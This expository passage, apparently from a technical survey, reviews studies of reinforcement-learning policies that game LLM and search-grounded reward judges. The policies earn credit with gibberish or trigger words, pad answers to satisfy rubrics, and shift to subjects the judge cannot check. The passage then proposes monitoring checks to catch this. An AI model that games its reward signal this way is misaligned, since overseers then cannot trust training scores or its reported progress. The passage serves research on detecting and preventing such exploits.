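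To check whether the reward still tracks the truth, a developer needs evidence that the reward doesn't already use. The pages a search-grounded judge retrieves don't qualify, because the judge uses them to reach its verdict.

### Why a good test score can mislead

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of labeled responses, but training changes the responses the judge has to score. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a small judge that compares math answers with reference answers. On a difficult test set, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. They then used it in training to recheck answers that a rule-based program had rejected.

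After about 450 steps of training with the fine-tuned judge, the policy began to earn reward with a single "{" or long strings of gibberish. The original judge was less accurate on the test set but didn't have this problem in the same setup. The policy trained with the original judge averaged 57.3% on six math benchmarks, against 55.6% for the best checkpoint trained with the fine-tuned one. The test answers came from models trying to solve the problems, so they probably included few answers like "{".

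Huang and colleagues noticed the problem by having GPT-4o rescore responses to 1,000 training prompts at every checkpoint. The fine-tuned judge's scores rose sharply while GPT-4o's fell.

A judge can also become less accurate while the policy's answers still make sense. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one of them, a judge without reference answers recognized 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. That study compared different models rather than following one policy through training, so it suggests, but doesn't measure, how a judge's accuracy might change during training.

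### Random errors and errors a policy can find

Gupta and Joshi argue that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. An error is random if its chance depends only on whether the response is correct. Let $\rho^+$ be the probability that the judge accepts a wrong response and $\rho^-$ the probability that it rejects a correct one. The average difference in reward between correct and wrong responses is then

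$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

$J$ is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts, the same gap as in the coverage model for single claims. If a judge accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 30% of correct ones, $J$ is 0.6, so the policy still learns in the right direction but from a weaker signal. The policy learns nothing useful when $J$ is zero and learns to give wrong answers when $J$ is negative.

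Some policies can tolerate a lot of random error in the reward. In one experiment in the review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still scored 72.0% on a math test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%. In another study, with a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. The idea that random errors merely slow learning is therefore only a rough rule, since a run can end before the policy catches up, and the penalty can keep it from ever catching up.

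A judge's error is more dangerous when the policy can trigger it by what it writes. When a judge accepted any arithmetic answer containing the word "python", the policy learned to use the word, and its accuracy was 0.6% instead of 85.6%. The policy didn't learn to use a trigger that worked only half the time, because the extra reward was too small.

A search-grounded judge makes some errors that the policy can exploit and some that it can't. The judge's verdict on a claim may vary by chance from one run to the next, which the policy can't exploit. But the policy can learn to exploit the judge by writing about immigration law instead of Leon Wildes. Coverage gaps are harder to classify, because the policy can't create or fill them but can learn to exploit them through its choice of subject.

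### Counting credits that stronger judges reject

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a policy's progress was real. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with a list of things a good answer should contain. The training judge was either GPT-4o mini, which agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 76% to 83% of list items, or GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%.

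Every 25 steps, they looked at the items the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Because a credit counts as wrong only if all three panel models reject it, the true rates may be higher. Each setting had only one training run, although larger policies showed the same pattern with the weak judge on medical questions.

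The mistakes would also be easy to make when comparing a claim with a web page. In about a third of cases, the judge gave full credit when only part of a requirement was met, much as a judge might mark "Ma was born in Paris in 1951" as supported because a page confirms the birthplace. In most of the other cases, it assumed something the answer didn't say or treated a related idea as the same one.

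Training with the strong judge made the medical answers more complete, but the panel, judging without the lists, still preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The lists mostly rewarded the presence of information, so the policy gained more by adding material than by avoiding mistakes.

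Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the list in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the list was removed. With the weak judge, this difference stopped shrinking around the time the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. This is consistent with Moya and colleagues' proof, which rules out only a guaranteed alarm, because the warning sign relies on the assumption that answers written with the list are good. A developer might try retrieved pages in place of the list, but that seems to be untested, and the signal would be misleading if the pages were wrong.

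### Damaging one part of an exact judge

A panel can be wrong too. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task that has an exact answer. A set of rules allows or blocks a software agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool the agent tries to use. A 4-billion-parameter policy explains each decision by naming the features that mattered. Because there are only 124,416 possible cases, a program can work out exactly which features those are, and the true score measures how well the explanation matches them.

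The researchers damaged one part of this exact judge at a time, trained the policy on the damaged score for 150 steps, and recorded the true score of every response. Before training, they also measured how often each judge preferred the worse of two explanations. The true score on new cases was 0.731 at the start. Where the last column has two numbers, they come from two runs.

| Damage to the judge | Chance of preferring the worse explanation | True score after training |
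|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| One rule missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Related features lumped together | 0.03 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| A language model identifies the features named | 0.09 | 0.865 |
| Each feature misread with 5% probability | 0.04 | 0.821 |
| Each feature misread with 15% probability | 0.14 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Each feature misread with 30% probability | 0.31 | 0.641 |
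| No penalty for naming irrelevant features | 0.13 | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.50 | 0.714 |

The missing rule is the closest match to missing or outdated evidence, and the random errors and the language model resemble misread evidence, but the comparison is loose. The missing rule did little harm because the judge scored every explanation of a decision against the same incomplete rules, so the better explanations still mostly scored higher. The policy also couldn't choose which decision to explain. A policy that writes biographies can choose its claims, so missing pages can do more damage because the policy can earn reward by changing the subject.

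Random misreading did more harm than the simple rule suggests. When the judge had a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features, it misread at least one in about 80% of explanations, and the policy was worse after training than before. For a search-grounded judge, such errors would matter most under an all-or-nothing rule, where one misread claim can reverse the result.

The judge that only checked for sufficient features encouraged padding. In one run, the judge's score reached 0.940 on new cases while the true score fell to 0.667. The policy named more features, but its explanations shrank from 65 words to 57. The damage recurred in all ten further runs with this judge, clearly in seven, but was much smaller (0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally). The test before training therefore identifies a dangerous judge better than it predicts how much harm the judge will do.

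### Predicting the first exploit

A weakness matters only if the policy stumbles on it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply two rates measured before training:

$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat p\,f$$

If a training step has $N$ responses, the starting policy uses a certain trick in a share $\hat p$ of them, and the judge wrongly accepts a share $f$ of those, then the trick earns reward about $N\hat p f$ times per step. For example, if 3% of 256 responses use the trick and the judge accepts 60% of them, it earns reward about 4.6 times per step.

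The test used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, seven judges of math answers and 14 known tricks, such as replying only "Thought process:". In the 12 main runs where a trick took hold, the trick with the highest exposure always took hold first. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that trick in six runs, and the policy's rate alone in two. The judge's ordinary accuracy predicted poorly which runs would go wrong.

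Tricks became common only on hard problems. Few honest answers to these problems are rewarded, so GRPO gives each accepted trick about 2.6 times the advantage it gets on easy ones. Prompts about obscure people might have a similar effect.

Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the model to use the tricks, since only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model contained one. Models may exploit a search-grounded judge without such fine-tuning. Many biographies from Amatya and colleagues' lightly trained models already contained supported but irrelevant claims. The exposure formula assumes an all-or-nothing reward, but a developer could still measure how often the starting model switches to general background, and how much more often the judge marks those sentences as supported than it does specific ones.

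### Checks for a judge that searches

None of the judges in these studies searches the web, so their error rates and the number of steps before a policy exploits them don't carry over to judges that do. A policy can still exploit a searching judge's errors in the same way, because GRPO reinforces whatever the judge rewards, whether the judge consults a reference answer or web pages. Search also makes new kinds of error possible, which require additional checks.

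A developer can rescore a few hundred responses from each checkpoint with a different search engine or document collection, keeping the same language model to read the results. The two sets of scores will differ from the start, so the warning sign is a difference that grows during training. If precision rises from 35% to 60% with the training engine but only from 30% to 33% with the other engine, the policy may have adapted to gaps or bad pages in the training engine's index. It may also have learned to make true claims that only the training engine can confirm, so someone still has to check the claims that the two engines score differently.

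This check won't reveal an error that has been copied across many pages and turns up in both engines' results, or one that the shared reader makes with both sets of results. Judges often make the same mistakes, so also using a different reader, as Xilun Chen and colleagues did for their final evaluation, helps less than it might seem. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review found that nine leading judges provided only about two independent votes.

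Saving each query, search result and verdict lets researchers rerun the judge one part at a time. Rerunning the reader on the saved pages shows how much its verdicts vary by chance. At the rate in Pavlíček and colleagues' repeat test, about three verdicts would change in a 30-claim biography. Repeating the searches for responses from the start of training shows how much the web has changed. If those old responses now score five points higher, some of the policy's apparent progress may come from changes in the web.

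Replay can't expose a stable error, such as trust in a false page, so perfect agreement between runs doesn't make the verdicts true.

**A rise in claims that no evidence settles can be a sign.** Measuring it requires three labels (supported, contradicted and unsettled), while VeriScore has two. Suppose that 50% of claims are supported at the start, 20% are contradicted and 30% are unsettled, and that a contradiction-based reward brings contradictions down to 5%. The share of claims not contradicted is then 95%, whether the other claims are supported or unsettled. If supported claims rise to 75%, the policy has probably become more accurate, but if unsettled claims rise to 60%, it has probably moved to subjects the judge can't check.

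With a support-based reward, a fall in unsettled claims is harder to interpret, because the policy may be inventing less or avoiding obscure subjects. Counting unsettled claims separately for famous and obscure subjects can help distinguish the two. The count misses false claims that an unreliable page supports, and it works only if the judge reports when it has found nothing, which Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checker often failed to do.

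**Tracking relevance and length separately from precision** can reveal padding, a change of subject or a retreat into very short answers. Length should be measured in claims as well as words, since Arunkumar and colleagues' policy padded its explanations while making them shorter. A single combined score can hide the problem. In the same researchers' test on real access rules, a padding policy had the highest combined score of any version because it named almost every feature.

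Measures of relevance and length don't reveal inaccuracy, because a false claim can be relevant and concise. Automatic relevance scores also need checking, since annotators in Amatya and colleagues' study often disagreed with the study's filter. A shorter answer may be an improvement, as the Binary RAR biographies suggest.

**People can check a sample of the judge's verdicts against the retrieved pages.** They can notice that a page is about a namesake, supports only half a claim, or comes from an unreliable site. They should check rejected claims too, because both kinds of error affect $J$. Suppose VeriScore supports 35% of the claims in a set of biographies, and people would confirm 97% of its acceptances and 65% of its rejections, as Amatya and colleagues' annotators did. It then accepts about 2% of false claims and rejects 40% of true ones, so $J$ is about 0.58. Gupta and Joshi recommend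 measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. A fall in $J$ would mean the judge has become worse at separating true claims from false ones, even if its score on the original test set hasn't changed.

People should also be able to search for themselves, because if they see only the pages the judge saw, they may repeat its mistakes when a page is false or the decisive page is missing. This is expensive, since at the price Min and colleagues paid, checking 100 biographies at each of ten checkpoints would cost about $4,000.

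A random sample can also miss an exploit while it is still rare. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the rarest exploit that later took hold earned reward in about 0.75% of responses at the start. A random sample of 100 responses would miss such an exploit almost half the time. People are more likely to find one if part of the sample comes from responses whose scores differ widely between two search engines, or from prompts on which the reward has risen fastest.
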